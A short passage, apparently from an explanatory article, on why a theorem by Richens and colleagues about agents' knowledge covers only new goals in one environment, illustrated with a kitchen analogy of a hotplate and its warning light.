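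The theorem also covers only new goals in a single environment, whereas the Genie teams want agents that can cope with new environments, which Richens and colleagues explain requires more knowledge. Suppose that in one kitchen a hotplate and its warning light always go on and off together. An agent can reach every goal in that kitchen without knowing whether the heat turns on the light or the light turns on the heat. But in a kitchen where the bulb has burned out, an agent that believes the light turns on the heat may touch a hot plate. Practice in many kitchens, some with broken bulbs, would correct this belief, provided that their hotplates get hot whether or not the light is on.
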